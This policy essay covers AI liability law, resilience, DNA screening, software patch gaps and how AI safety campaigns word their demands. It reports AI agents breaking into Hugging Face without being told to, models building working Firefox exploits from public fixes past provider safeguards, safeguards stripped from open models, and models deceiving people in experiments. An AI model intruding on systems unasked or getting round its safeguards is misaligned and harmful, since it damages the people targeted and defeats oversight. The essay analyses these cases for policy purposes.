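The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the product liability rules of 1985. It applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026, and it counts software as a product. Its preamble, which the legal database Lexaris reproduces, extends this to software that people use over the internet and treats AI providers as manufacturers. Member states must write the directive into national law, and some are late. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung* ("New product liability"), reports that five days before the deadline, Austria's government had not submitted a bill to parliament.

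The directive helps victims in several ways:

- A company must hand over relevant evidence if the victim has a plausible case. If it refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim only has to show that a defect or its causal role is likely. The company can then try to prove otherwise.
- A third party's contribution to the harm, such as a hacker's, doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes.
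- If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's European representative.

Free and open-source software is exempt only if it is developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A hobbyist who publishes a model for free is probably exempt. A company such as Moonshot, which sells access to its models and charges large hosts, would have trouble claiming the exemption, because under the directive commercial supply can be free of charge. Its lawyers might argue instead that a file of weights alone is information, which under the preamble isn't a product. Courts haven't settled this yet. A business that builds a paid product on the hobbyist's model is liable for defects in the model too.

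The directive covers death, injury, private property and private data, but not pure financial loss. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) ("AI agents") gives the example of JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes. The directive wouldn't have helped Hugging Face either, because only human beings can claim, and a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that it never put the product on the market or into service. It also has a defence if scientific knowledge at the time didn't allow anyone to discover the defect, and AI developers are likely to use this defence often.

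A second law, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to prove fault and causation in negligence claims. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 and later withdrew it. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for such a law, prompted partly by harm that AI agents caused during testing. But *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the parties that normally support the Commission disagree about reviving it.

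### What American law covers

In the United States, most claims rely on general state law. In June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI, alleging that the company marketed ChatGPT to children while hiding its dangers. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026) calls this the first such suit by a state. Boone reports that by November at least eight states were suing over the chatbot. Liability works best in cases like these, which have identifiable victims, a rich defendant and written records of the conversations.

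Bills in Congress differ on whether to expand or limit AI developers' liability. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let victims sue in federal court. It would also require foreign developers to name an agent in the United States who can receive lawsuits. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, from June 2025, would protect developers from some claims when professionals such as doctors use their tools, if the developers publish certain information. Rhode Island has considered a strict liability bill.

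Congress could also pre-empt state law, or override it with a federal rule. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. When the idea returned that November, 36 state attorneys general wrote to Congress to oppose it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*. The following month President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

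California's suit relies on laws that have no AI provisions, so it might survive a narrow pre-emption clause, but a broad one could end it. Campaigners should insist that any federal AI law explicitly preserve ordinary state claims.

### What happens to a claim as AI spreads

If a gang runs an open-weight model on its own machine to write ransomware that shuts down a hospital, no company has a record of that use. Even if police seize the machine and identify the model, its developer can argue that the gang would otherwise have used one of ten others. Courts usually ask whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's act. The more widely a capability has spread, the more easily each developer can argue that the harm would have happened anyway.

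California's Supreme Court faced a related problem in 1980, in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories*. Women harmed before birth by the drug DES couldn't tell which company had made their mothers' pills. The court let them seek damages from the manufacturers in proportion to each company's market share. A legislature could try this for AI, but the pills were all the same drug, whereas models differ in what they can do and how well their developers protect them.

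The gang may also have altered the model. Under the European directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product and supplies it to others counts as its manufacturer, but a criminal gang is unlikely to pay damages. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) explains that product liability in the United States generally doesn't cover misuse or modification that the maker couldn't reasonably foresee. This gives developers of open models only limited protection, because they know that people remove safeguards. Weil thinks Meta could plausibly be liable if terrorists used a modified version of one of its open models to build a biological weapon.

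Developers may also argue that a user who gets around a model's safeguards breaks the chain of causation. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) proposes allowing this defence only for sophisticated attacks, so that developers couldn't benefit from weak safeguards. That limit is reasonable for closed models, but it would leave developers of open-weight models exposed to most claims, because the safeguards on those models are easy to remove.

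Foreign developers are harder to hold liable. Weil (2024) warns in *The limits of liability* that a court may be unable to enforce its judgment against a company with few assets in the country. Treaties could require countries to enforce one another's judgments, but China and the United States are unlikely to sign one with each other. Europe's rule on importers helps when a business brings in the product. But if a user downloads the weights directly from a Chinese server, there may be no importer, and if the developer is also anonymous, the victim has nobody to sue.

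Some harms have no clear defendant even when everyone involved can be identified. Weil doesn't think a company could be liable if its open model helped Chinese rivals catch up and an American competitor responded by rushing out a dangerous system. Liability therefore can't make developers pay for speeding up the AI race, although that may be one of the most serious effects of publishing a model.

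### Who remains within reach

| Possible defendant | Why a court can reach them | Weakness of a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Large developers | They have money, a known address and records of their tests | They may blame a criminal user, and the harm may exceed their assets |
| Companies that host models | They sell access, and can keep records and refuse customers | They often didn't train the model |
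| Cloud providers | They have money and know who rents their chips | They usually can't see what a customer's model is doing |
| Businesses that deploy AI | They chose the model and often deal directly with the victim | They may be small, or use contracts to shift losses |

Most people will encounter AI through one of these businesses, no matter how many free models exist. A patient harmed by a hospital's AI system can sue the hospital whether the model came from OpenAI or an anonymous programmer. Campaigns can therefore keep demanding liability for ordinary harms even as AI capabilities spread. One breach doesn't make liability useless, because money can repair much of the damage and the next victim can still sue.

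Liability is a weak tool against catastrophes, because a company can lose only what it has, and if nobody survives there will be no lawsuit. According to Weil, Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung think tort law should mainly fill gaps until regulators act, while Weil would make it the main approach. Weil has the better case for harms that a defendant can pay for, but the others are right to want rules for the largest risks that apply before any harm occurs.

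A campaign can make the demand more useful by asking for strict liability for companies that sell or deploy AI, easier access to evidence, and a duty on hosts to keep records long enough to investigate an accident. It could also ask for compulsory insurance, with the required coverage rising with a model's dangerous capabilities, as Weil proposes. A developer that could neither find an affordable policy nor set aside enough money would not be allowed to release its model. This would in effect be a pre-release test run by insurers, with the same gap for foreign developers.

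## Demanding rules on use and defences against misuse

Liability mostly compensates victims afterwards, and the victim of a gang that runs a downloaded model may have nobody to sue. A campaign can instead accept that the model is public and try to prevent the harm by asking for laws on what people do with AI, checks on the materials an attacker would have to buy, or better protection for likely targets.

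### The adaptation buffer

In the 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, former OpenAI board member Helen Toner argues that governments shouldn't try to keep capable models scarce indefinitely. She still accepts most of the case for alarm. She agrees that AI may make it much easier to attack a power grid or release a pathogen, that some people will try, and that one success could kill thousands or even millions.

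As with compute thresholds, a rule meant to keep one capability from terrorists, such as help with engineering smallpox, has to cover more people as that capability gets cheaper. Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors would start by monitoring enrichment plants and end up monitoring everyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium.

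Toner would treat the time before a capability spreads as an "adaptation buffer" that society should use to build defences. The buffer starts when people can clearly see the capability coming and ends when it is widely available. If testers can predict a capability six months before any closed model has it, and open-weight models catch up four months after the first closed model, defenders have ten months, although the published lag between closed and open models is only four.

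Better forecasting therefore makes the buffer start earlier, and modest delays to open releases make it end later. Toner supports both. She also suspects that many advocates of nonproliferation really want a delay of a year or two and worry at least as much about AI taking over, but talk about terrorists because that sounds more respectable. Campaigners who argue from terrorism in this way will seem to be asking for permanent surveillance, so they should say how long they want a restriction to last.

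A buffer can run out while governments do little. In 2025 Toner thought the buffer for AI that helps novices make known pathogens had already begun, because OpenAI had reported that its models were close to giving such help. Open-weight models have since come within months of closed ones on biological tests, so most of that buffer is probably gone.

### Resilience and its critics

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues had already argued in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) that controlling which AI systems exist gets harder as the number of developers grows, and that such controls block good uses along with bad ones. They wanted society to reduce the expected harm from capabilities that have already spread.

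Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect highly capable models to remain widely available. They say resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it, is the most neglected defence against AI risks and "must become central". Kapoor and Narayanan explain why in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* Nonproliferation relies on a single chokepoint, so one breakthrough that made models cheaper to train could defeat it, whereas resilience spreads defences across society.

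Kapoor and Narayanan's best precedent is software that automatically searches other software for flaws. These tools have outperformed humans for years and anyone could download them, yet they came to be used mainly for defence, partly because defenders have deeper access to their own systems. They admit that the internet's early years were still painful, with fifteen-year-olds bringing down leading shopping sites and search engines.

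Some critics reject the broader view that AI is a "normal technology". In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens thinks AI might change what it means to be human more than any earlier invention. This disagreement matters less here than it seems to, because hospitals need protection from hackers either way.

A more damaging objection follows from Kapoor and colleagues' own view that AI will transform society slowly because people and organisations change slowly. A hospital installing new defences faces that delay, but attackers such as criminal gangs can skip it, as Kapoor and Narayanan accept. This is a reason to expect defenders to fall behind unless somebody pays for them to move faster.

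It isn't obvious who would pay for resilience. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that whoever invests in it bears the cost while everyone benefits, so too few invest. Kapoor and Narayanan add that resilience requires Congress, several agencies and thousands of local bodies to cooperate, which the American government is bad at. Restricting a few AI companies looks easier. The OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to "societal resilience in the age of AI", according to Woollaston (2026), in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* But a single donor connected to an AI company will decide where that money goes. Pan and Cheng (2025), in *Unleashing AI for Peace*, would instead tax AI products according to how much they could contribute to weapons of mass destruction, and spend the revenue on preventing such weapons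 from spreading. They concede that nobody can yet measure that contribution precisely.

Toner, Kapoor and Narayanan don't reject all controls on models. Toner thinks chip controls can realistically limit who builds frontier systems, and Kapoor and Narayanan call them a modest intervention. They also think that testing before release, done well, could give defenders time. A campaign can therefore ask for both resilience and limits on new models, though it may have to choose which to prioritise.

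### Rules on what people do with AI

A use-based rule applies to what somebody does with AI, whoever made the model. The European Union's AI Act, for example, bans some practices, including social scoring and certain real-time biometric identification, and sets conditions for "high-risk" uses such as choosing job applicants, deciding who gets credit, and policing.

In July 2026 the EU postponed its main rules on high-risk AI from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, because the technical standards companies need to comply weren't ready. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* gives later dates for AI in regulated products such as toys and medical devices (August 2028) and for systems meant for public authorities (August 2030). The spread of AI didn't cause the delay, and an employer that screens applicants will be just as easy to find in 2027, even if many more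 free models exist by then.

The same amendment added a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. It took effect on 2 December 2026, and it treats two groups differently:

- A provider, which puts the system on the market, breaks the ban if the system is meant for making such images. It also breaks the ban if users can foreseeably and repeatedly make them without significant technical changes, and the provider has not taken reasonable precautions.
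- A deployer, which uses the system, breaks the ban only if it uses the system for that purpose.

The provider rule covers an ordinary image generator with no filters as well as a "nudification" app. It probably doesn't cover the developer of an open-weight model that makes such images only after someone retrains it, at least if a court considers retraining a significant change. The Act doesn't count people acting in a purely personal capacity as deployers, so a teenager who makes a fake image of a classmate at home is a matter for national criminal law.

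Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. National market surveillance authorities are the main enforcers (Kitson, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, 2026). A day after the ban began, nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). One day is too early to call the ban a failure, but the sites' continued availability shows that a law alone doesn't take websites offline. The Greens/EFA group in the European Parliament was already campaigning for enforcement. Its *Protect women from AI nudifier apps* cites research that found sexualised deepfakes of 147 European politicians, 138 of them women.

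The sites are easy to find because they have to attract customers. They also need hosting and payment companies, and European courts have jurisdiction over many of these. A campaign could ask for a public list of the authorities' cases and a deadline for acting on each complaint.

American law focuses on publication. The Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires online platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The removal rule applies whichever model made the image, and the platform doesn't need to know which one it was.

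Laws against AI misuse can be worth having despite the common objection that criminals ignore them. Some criminals do, but people also break fraud laws, which are still useful because police catch some offenders and most businesses comply. Stopping most cases is enough for a law against sexual deepfakes to succeed, but not for one against engineered pandemics.

Campaigns can keep demanding rules on use for businesses that serve the public. Against a private group planning an attack, such rules mainly give prosecutors an extra offence to charge, which won't deter anyone prepared to commit mass murder.

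### Checks on synthetic DNA

A biological attack still requires physical steps that a downloaded model can't perform. An attacker has to obtain materials, get access to specialised equipment, and acquire practical skills that are hard to learn from text. Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to intervene at these steps, partly because doing so also helps against attackers who don't use AI.

The best-known proposal concerns companies that make DNA from sequence files that scientists send them. A supplier that screens its orders compares each sequence with those of dangerous organisms and toxins. If it finds a match, it checks that the customer has a legitimate reason for the order. If something looks wrong, a specialist reviews the order before it ships.

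Many large suppliers already screen voluntarily, but screening costs money, and a supplier that skips it can be cheaper and faster. Screening also needs to be nearly universal, because an attacker needs only one supplier that doesn't screen. In the United States, President Biden's 2023 AI order led to a framework that required federally funded researchers to buy from suppliers that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it. An executive order is a weak basis for such a rule because the next president can change it, and a condition on federal funding doesn't cover customers who spend their own money.

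Compulsory screening does much better on the five questions than limits on models do. Suppliers are identifiable companies, and there are far fewer of them than people who can download a model. Inspectors can place test orders to catch suppliers that cheat, which is a form of what Kapoor and Narayanan call offensive red-teaming. Honest customers usually face a short delay.

DNA is a weaker chokepoint than uranium, though. A laboratory can cheaply copy DNA it has received, but it can't turn 28 kg of uranium into more, so a single mistaken shipment of DNA could matter a great deal. AI can also help people design harmful proteins that don't closely resemble anything on a supplier's list, so screening software needs constant updating. Some machines now make DNA in the customer's own laboratory, and as they improve, a law that covers only mail-order suppliers will protect less. The law should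 therefore cover the machines' manufacturers too.

UN Security Council Resolution 1540 gives campaigns a legal basis for asking every country to act, because it already obliges all states to have effective laws against non-state groups acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Pan and Cheng want governments to affirm that this duty extends to the risks from AI. A campaign could go further and ask each government to report whether it requires its DNA suppliers to screen.

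Mandatory screening will remain worth demanding, provided that governments keep it up to date. Since screening can't catch everything, Toner also suggests measures that don't depend on anyone obeying a rule: stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring for outbreaks, and developing vaccines and drugs that work against many pathogens.

### Repairing software before attackers use the flaws

Software defenders have made the most use of a buffer so far. In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. By September, anyone could download GLM-5.3, a model with similar abilities.

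Firefox is an example of what that access can achieve. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that one Firefox release fixed 271 vulnerabilities that an early version of Mythos Preview had found. Willison records that Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in April 2026, up from 20 to 30 a month in 2025.

Even so, Firefox remained vulnerable during the "patch gap", the time between a fix becoming public and users receiving it, because a published fix reveals that a flaw exists. In October, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) described an Epoch AI experiment in which researchers gave GLM-5.3 only information that was public when each Firefox version came out. The model produced working attacks on all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, and no provider's safeguards stopped it. Each attack let the attacker read files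 on a user's computer if the user simply visited a web page.

Each attack cost about $1,000 in compute and took between 12 and 48 hours. Firefox now has a new release every week, so at that price an attacker could attack every release for roughly $52,000 a year. That figure excludes preparation, and the researchers spent over $100,000 in total. The attacks on the most recent versions relied on an additional flaw that Mozilla hadn't known about and has since fixed, so later attempts should be harder. The researchers spent about as much on similar attacks on Google Chrome, which failed, but they don't consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe.

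Closed models could do this earlier in the year. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* reports that Mythos Preview built working attacks from 8 of 18 recent Firefox fixes and produced 8 complete attacks in tests on 21 fixes to the core of Windows. Real attackers are also fast. Digital Today cites a Google report in which criminals exploited one flaw 20 hours after its disclosure and another in less than 10 hours.

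Organisations are much slower. Anthropic puts the median patch gap for Firefox at 19 days, and says that fixes for business software can take many weeks or months to install. Hospitals and utilities have more trouble because they can't easily switch off equipment. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) explains that security teams often have to test a fix first in case it crashes the system, and that many fixes need downtime. Most attacks already target known flaws that the victim hasn't patched.

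The table shows how many days a user is exposed if an attack takes 30 days or two days to build. Thirty days is an assumed figure for skilled people working without AI, and two days is the longest Epoch AI allowed. The two slowest installation times are also illustrative.

| When the user has the fix | Days exposed if the attack takes 30 days | Days exposed if the attack takes 2 days |
|---|---|---|
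| 7 days after it becomes public | 0 | 5 |
| 19 days | 0 | 17 |
| 60 days | 30 | 58 |
| 120 days | 90 | 118 |

Faster attacks add at most 28 days of exposure for any user, but they matter most for people who used to be safe, such as those who installed fixes within three weeks. A hospital that takes 120 days to install them was already in danger, and AI increases that danger mainly by letting many more people carry out the attack.

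The same hospital would also waste most of a head start. Suppose a defender uses early access to find a flaw in a medical system on the first day, the manufacturer takes 30 days to write a fix, and the hospital installs it on day 150. If open-weight models catch up after four months, the hospital is about a month late, but if they take seven months, it has two months to spare. AISI describes the lag it measured, four to seven months, as preparation time for defenders. On these assumptions, some hospitals would install the fix in time and others wouldn't.

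Attacks are also far cheaper than defence. If 1,000 hospitals each spent $5,000 testing and installing a single fix, they would spend $5 million to stop an attack that cost $1,000 to build. That can still be worth the money, because one ransomware attack can cost a hospital millions. But a hospital that patches quickly doesn't save the others money. This is Mengesha's point about underinvestment, and it justifies public funding.

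Campaigns can make separate demands of software makers, AI developers and governments. Ament and colleagues advise software makers to keep fixes private until they are ready to ship, and to move them from testing to release faster. This is awkward for open-source projects, which normally work in public. AI developers could give defenders access to new models for a fixed period before general release, including the companies that supply hospitals, water systems and power grids. Kapoor and Narayanan consider Project Glasswing and OpenAI's cybersecurity grants important but insufficient, because schools, hospitals and small government agencies lack the staff to use what these programmes find. Governments could pay for those staff, and for spare equipment that lets a hospital update one machine while another keeps running.

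Campaigns can still demand faster patching after a capability spreads. An installed patch works against every attacker who relies on the flaw it fixes, and it doesn't require criminals or the Chinese government to comply. Early access only gives defenders more time, and its value depends on how many patches people install before the capability spreads.

### Systems that act without being asked

Rules on users are designed for cases where a person decides to do harm. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, nobody had told them to, so no user had broken a rule. Governments can hold the developer responsible for testing dangerous models carelessly, but that is a duty on developers rather than a rule on use.

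Defences help somewhat more, because repairing a flaw stops AI agents as well as human hackers. Checks on DNA orders might also catch an AI system that placed an order by itself, if the supplier verifies who the customer is. These protections are less reliable against a system much more capable than the people who built them, because it could search all of them at once for the weakest point.

Toner excludes this danger from her argument. She writes that people have long experience of adapting when criminals get new tools, but none of dealing with machines more capable than themselves, and she is much less confident that adaptation would work there. Campaigners who mainly fear losing control of AI shouldn't accept resilience as a substitute for limits on training because, even if it protects hospitals, it leaves companies free to build the system they are worried about.

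## Choosing and wording a set of demands

No single rule covers both the models people have already downloaded and those nobody has built yet, so most campaigns need more than one demand. They also have to word each demand so that it still makes sense after the next model comes out.

### Nuclear demands and their AI counterparts

Many AI campaigners borrow from the nuclear movement. The table gives the nearest AI demand for seven classic nuclear ones.

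| Nuclear demand | Nearest AI demand | Who it binds | Verdict | How long it holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | A halt to training more capable models | Developers in the United States and China | Time-buying, because a halt only postpones | While both governments comply; four months to a little over a year if only America does |
| Test ban | A cap on the compute of any one training run | Anyone with thousands of chips | Time-buying, because methods improve | 9 to 28 months for a capability that now needs ten times the cap |
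| Fissile cut-off | A limit on making advanced AI chips | TSMC and a few other manufacturers | Time-buying, because existing chips can train frontier models | Weakens every year as methods improve |
| Export controls | Limits on selling and renting chips to China | Nvidia, ASML and cloud companies | Time-buying, because China is building its own industry | Probably until the 2030s for total compute, but only months for the best model |
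| Inspection agency | Inspectors who count chips and test closed models | Owners of large data centres, and closed-model developers | Lasting, because both are easy to find | Indefinitely, though it misses small clusters and downloaded models |
| No first use | A promise not to be the first to attack hospitals or power grids with AI | Governments | Lasting if victims can trace an attack, otherwise unenforceable | Indefinitely, because it doesn't depend on who has the models |
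| Disarmament | Deletion of dangerous models that already exist | Everyone with a copy | Unenforceable for open weights, because one copy is enough | Not at all, though a company can still withdraw a closed model |

Disarmament is the nonproliferation demand that applies least well to AI. The United States and Russia have dismantled tens of thousands of warheads since the 1980s. Each warhead dismantled left the world with one fewer, but deleting a copy of an AI model achieves nothing if other people keep theirs.

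Campaigners should avoid the phrase "test ban". A cap on training runs resembles a nuclear test ban, but the phrase could suggest that AI safety groups want fewer tests, when they want more.

### From a worry to a demand

1. Name the capability and the harm. A regulator can't test for "dangerous AI", but can test whether a model breaks into a hospital's network without human help.
2. Date the lag. Write down who has the capability, since when, and how long followers have recently taken to catch up.
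3. Choose a target that few actors control, and check it against the five questions.
4. Pair each time-buying demand with a use for the time, and say who will do the work and who will pay.
5. Add a lasting demand as a fallback. It should still help if the capability spreads the day after the campaign wins.
6. Fix a date for review, before the short end of the lag runs out. A new open-weight model may be a reason to bring it forward.

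The second step should also allow for how long the campaign will take to win. If the adaptation buffer is ten months and a bill takes a year to pass, anyone can download the capability two months before the law exists. The European Union's AI Act took more than three years from proposal to law. A campaign with ten months should ask for something quicker, such as a company commitment or a regulator's use of existing powers, or aim its bill at a later capability.

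### A capability nobody has built

Suppose a campaign fears AI that designs and trains its own successors with nobody directing the work. Campaigners call this recursive self-improvement. The harm would be a rapid series of new models that nobody has had time to test, ending with one that people can't control.

No developer has done this yet, so there is no lag to measure. If past lags are a guide, others would follow two to ten months after the first, so the rule has to be in place before anyone succeeds. Few companies have enough chips to do this at the frontier, and most of them are American.

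A poor demand would be "Ban superintelligence now." This is better:

> "From July 2027, no AI company may start a large training run that its AI designed until a named employee has reviewed and approved the plan. Inspectors inside the companies should check that this happens. The US government should offer China the same rule and inspections. Independent researchers should spend the first year working out how to test whether people can control such systems, and Congress should then review the rule. Companies must always report incidents in which they lose control of an AI system."

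Nobody can yet define the system that the first version forbids, but an inspector can look for the act forbidden by the second. The second version also gives researchers work to do in the first year, and its reporting duty would still be useful if the rest failed. Its weak point is the approval, because an employee could sign a plan without understanding it. Inspectors would therefore have to question employees as well as collect signatures. Until China agreed, the rule would only provide extra time.

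### A capability that two or three companies have

GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, completed an attack on AISI's hardest simulated network. Suppose one or two other American companies can now match it. Open-weight models have recently trailed the leading models by four to seven months at hacking, so an open-weight model might complete the same attack between January and April 2027. Defenders would have one to four months from early December before that happens.

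"Keep AI hacking tools away from criminals" would be a poor demand, because the tools will probably reach criminals by spring whatever governments do. A campaign could ask for this instead:

> "By 15 January, every company whose AI can break into a well-defended network should let the firms that write software for hospitals, waterworks and power grids use that AI for free. Until the end of April, the company should check the identity of anyone else who uses it for security work. The government should pay hospitals to install the security fixes, and keep paying after criminals have the same tools."

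The better demand sets dates, while the poor one implied "for ever", and it binds two or three companies instead of every criminal. It also doesn't need a new law, which no legislature is likely to pass in time. The repairs are the fallback. The campaign should review its demand on 1 March or on the day an open-weight model completes the same network, whichever comes first.

### A capability anyone can download

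GLM-5.2, which refused none of SaferAI's biology tasks, has been public since June. For the help it can give, the lag is over.

A campaign might be tempted to demand that Z.ai take GLM-5.2 off the internet. Z.ai could comply within an hour and every existing copy would still work. A better demand leaves the model out entirely:

> "Every company that sells synthetic DNA, or machines that make it, must screen its orders and its customers. Inspectors should place secret test orders and publish the names of suppliers that fail. Officials should update the list of dangerous sequences at least once a year."

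Requiring DNA sellers to check their customers applies the rule to companies instead of people who have a copy of a model, and inspectors can keep enforcing it as models improve. Campaigners lose an obvious villain, which makes it harder to interest journalists, but "Check who is buying DNA" is still short enough for a placard.

Future models may give much more help than GLM-5.2. The campaign could also demand that developers wait for an independent biology test before publishing a more capable model, and use the delay to get the remaining suppliers to start screening.

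### What campaign groups ask for in late 2026

PauseAI, a volunteer movement with groups in more than 15 countries, asks for a pause on advanced general-purpose AI, eventually secured by a binding treaty. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, two of its members, da Rui and Fournes, call the pause a means to an end and say the group would back a better means if one emerged. They agree that a unilateral pause is not a long-term solution. The French group, Pause IA, helped to organise a march in Paris on 14 November from the American embassy to the Chinese one, and other marches were planned in three American cities. According to L'Agenda Militant Indépendant's *Grande marche à Paris pour un traité sur l'IA* ("Big march in Paris for a treaty on AI"), the organisers wanted Trump and Xi to agree to stop the AI arms race.

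ControlAI focuses on briefing lawmakers and wants governments to stop anyone, anywhere from developing superintelligence. Its *Superintelligent AI* lists the support of more than 125 British and 30 Canadian lawmakers. The group asks the Canadian government to negotiate a "trust but verify" regime, a Cold War arms control phrase that appears in its *Campaign Statement*.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has the longest list of demands. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, its president, Aguirre (2026), called for every country to have licensing, liability, a halt to the most dangerous capabilities and the power to shut unsafe companies out of its market. Four days later, in *We must pressure AI companies*, its policy director, Brakel (2026), added investment in hardware that could verify a future deal between the United States and China, and insisted that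 governments must not shield AI companies from liability. FLI counts 134,015 signatures on its older call for a prohibition on superintelligence.

| Demand | Group | Verdict | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pause backed by a treaty | PauseAI | Time-buying | A limit inspectors can count, and a plan for the time |
| A worldwide ban on superintelligence | ControlAI, FLI | Time-buying if it limits large training runs | A definition that works before the system exists |
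| A halt to recursive self-improvement | FLI | Time-buying | Inspectors inside the companies |
| Licences before development and before release | FLI | Lasting for closed models, time-buying for open weights | A way to include Chinese developers |
| Liability for companies, and criminal liability for executives | FLI | Lasting where courts have jurisdiction | Insurance for harms a company can't pay for |
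| Closing markets to unsafe companies | FLI | Lasting for products on sale | Another measure for downloaded models |
| Investment in verification hardware | FLI | A use for the time | A deadline, and Chinese participation |

FLI has the best mix of demands, because several would still work after AI capabilities spread and one prepares for a treaty. Criminal liability also partly addresses the problem of small developers that can't pay for the harm they cause, since an executive can go to prison even if the company has little money.

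ControlAI's definition of superintelligence, AI "more powerful than any individual, any company, or any nation", is hard to enforce because testers could confirm that a system met it only when it was too late. Calling for a ban "anywhere" also raises the question of countries that refuse to sign. MIRI's draft treaty would allow sanctions against them and, as a last resort, narrow cyber or military operations against their facilities. Anyone who campaigns for a worldwide ban should expect to be asked about such measures.

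On recursive self-improvement, FLI also signed AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), which points out that companies currently set, measure and judge their own limits. It asks governments to build on those limits to create a common threshold that outsiders verify. That is more practical than just calling for a halt. In November FLI also published a statement titled *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026). Singling out one company may attract attention, but even if Anthropic gave way, its rivals could carry on, so the world would gain little time.

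None of the demands in the table would help a hospital repair its software or make a DNA supplier screen its orders. These groups mainly fear losing control of AI, so the omission is understandable. A supporter who joined out of concern about ransomware should probably give some time to another campaign as well.

### How campaigns go wrong

A threshold can go out of date within months. In October 2024, PauseAI (2024) proposed to stop the training of models more powerful than GPT-4, defined as those with more than 10¹² weights, more than 10²⁵ FLOP of training, or capabilities likely to exceed GPT-4's. Three months later DeepSeek released R1, which was below both numerical limits yet reasoned much better than GPT-4. Only the capabilities criterion would have covered R1, and applying it requires judgement. People can now download Kimi K3, which is well over the limit on weights. A sign that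 a threshold is out of date is that a model below it can do what models above it could do when the campaign chose it.

One remedy is to replace the number with a trigger. The Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out* describes a treaty under which countries would pause when government AI safety institutes judged the risks unacceptable. Such a trigger wouldn't go out of date as methods improved, but the institutes would have to work quickly and be independent enough to reach conclusions their governments didn't want.

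A campaign can also win a law that binds only companies at home. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed an American ban on superintelligence and a pause on advanced AI until a new federal department, which would also have to seek international agreements, had written safety rules. In Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), Casar acknowledges that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a compulsory domestic pause without such an agreement. He replies that no other industry gets to rely on voluntary commitments. His reply is a good reason to bind American companies, but it doesn't address the worry about China.

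The bill's timing makes this worse. Setting up a department and writing its rules could easily take more than a year, but the American lead might last only four months. The pause would be safer if talks with China began the day it took effect and Congress had to review the pause before the lead ran out. If the most capable model available comes from a developer the law doesn't reach, the domestic win is failing.

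The same bill would ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the ability to deceive humans. That ability is easier to test for than superintelligence itself, but existing models have already deceived people in experiments. Unless the final text sets a high threshold, the bill could outlaw products that millions of people use.

Other campaigns promise to prevent what they can only delay. ControlAI says on its website that prohibiting superintelligence can prevent the risk of extinction. A prohibition might postpone that risk by many years, which would be an enormous achievement, but more people could violate the prohibition as training got cheaper. PauseAI was franker in its 2024 proposal, warning that training a superintelligence might eventually cost a few thousand dollars. But its suggested answer, limits on publishing training algorithms, is unenforceable.

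Words such as "never" and "keep out of the wrong hands" in a leaflet are a sign that the campaign is promising prevention. If it then gets a two-year delay, opponents will call it a failure, even if defenders used the two years well.

### Asking for more than governments can enforce now

da Rui and Fournes argue that the belief that a pause is impossible helps to make it so, because it stops people from trying. They describe a member of the European Parliament, Saskia Bricmont, who agreed with PauseAI but asked for more public support. In their view a movement can't rally behind a carefully hedged set of policies and needs "one clear, defensible demand". The people it attracts would then help any serious safety policy, including more modest ones. They also expect a crisis to open a brief opportunity, which only a movement that already exists could use.

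The nuclear freeze campaign gives this some support. About a million people joined a disarmament rally in New York in June 1982. The freeze never happened, but in 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate a class of missiles. Historians disagree about how much credit the movement deserves. PauseAI is still far smaller, and the largest AI safety protest that da Rui and Fournes mention had 300 participants.

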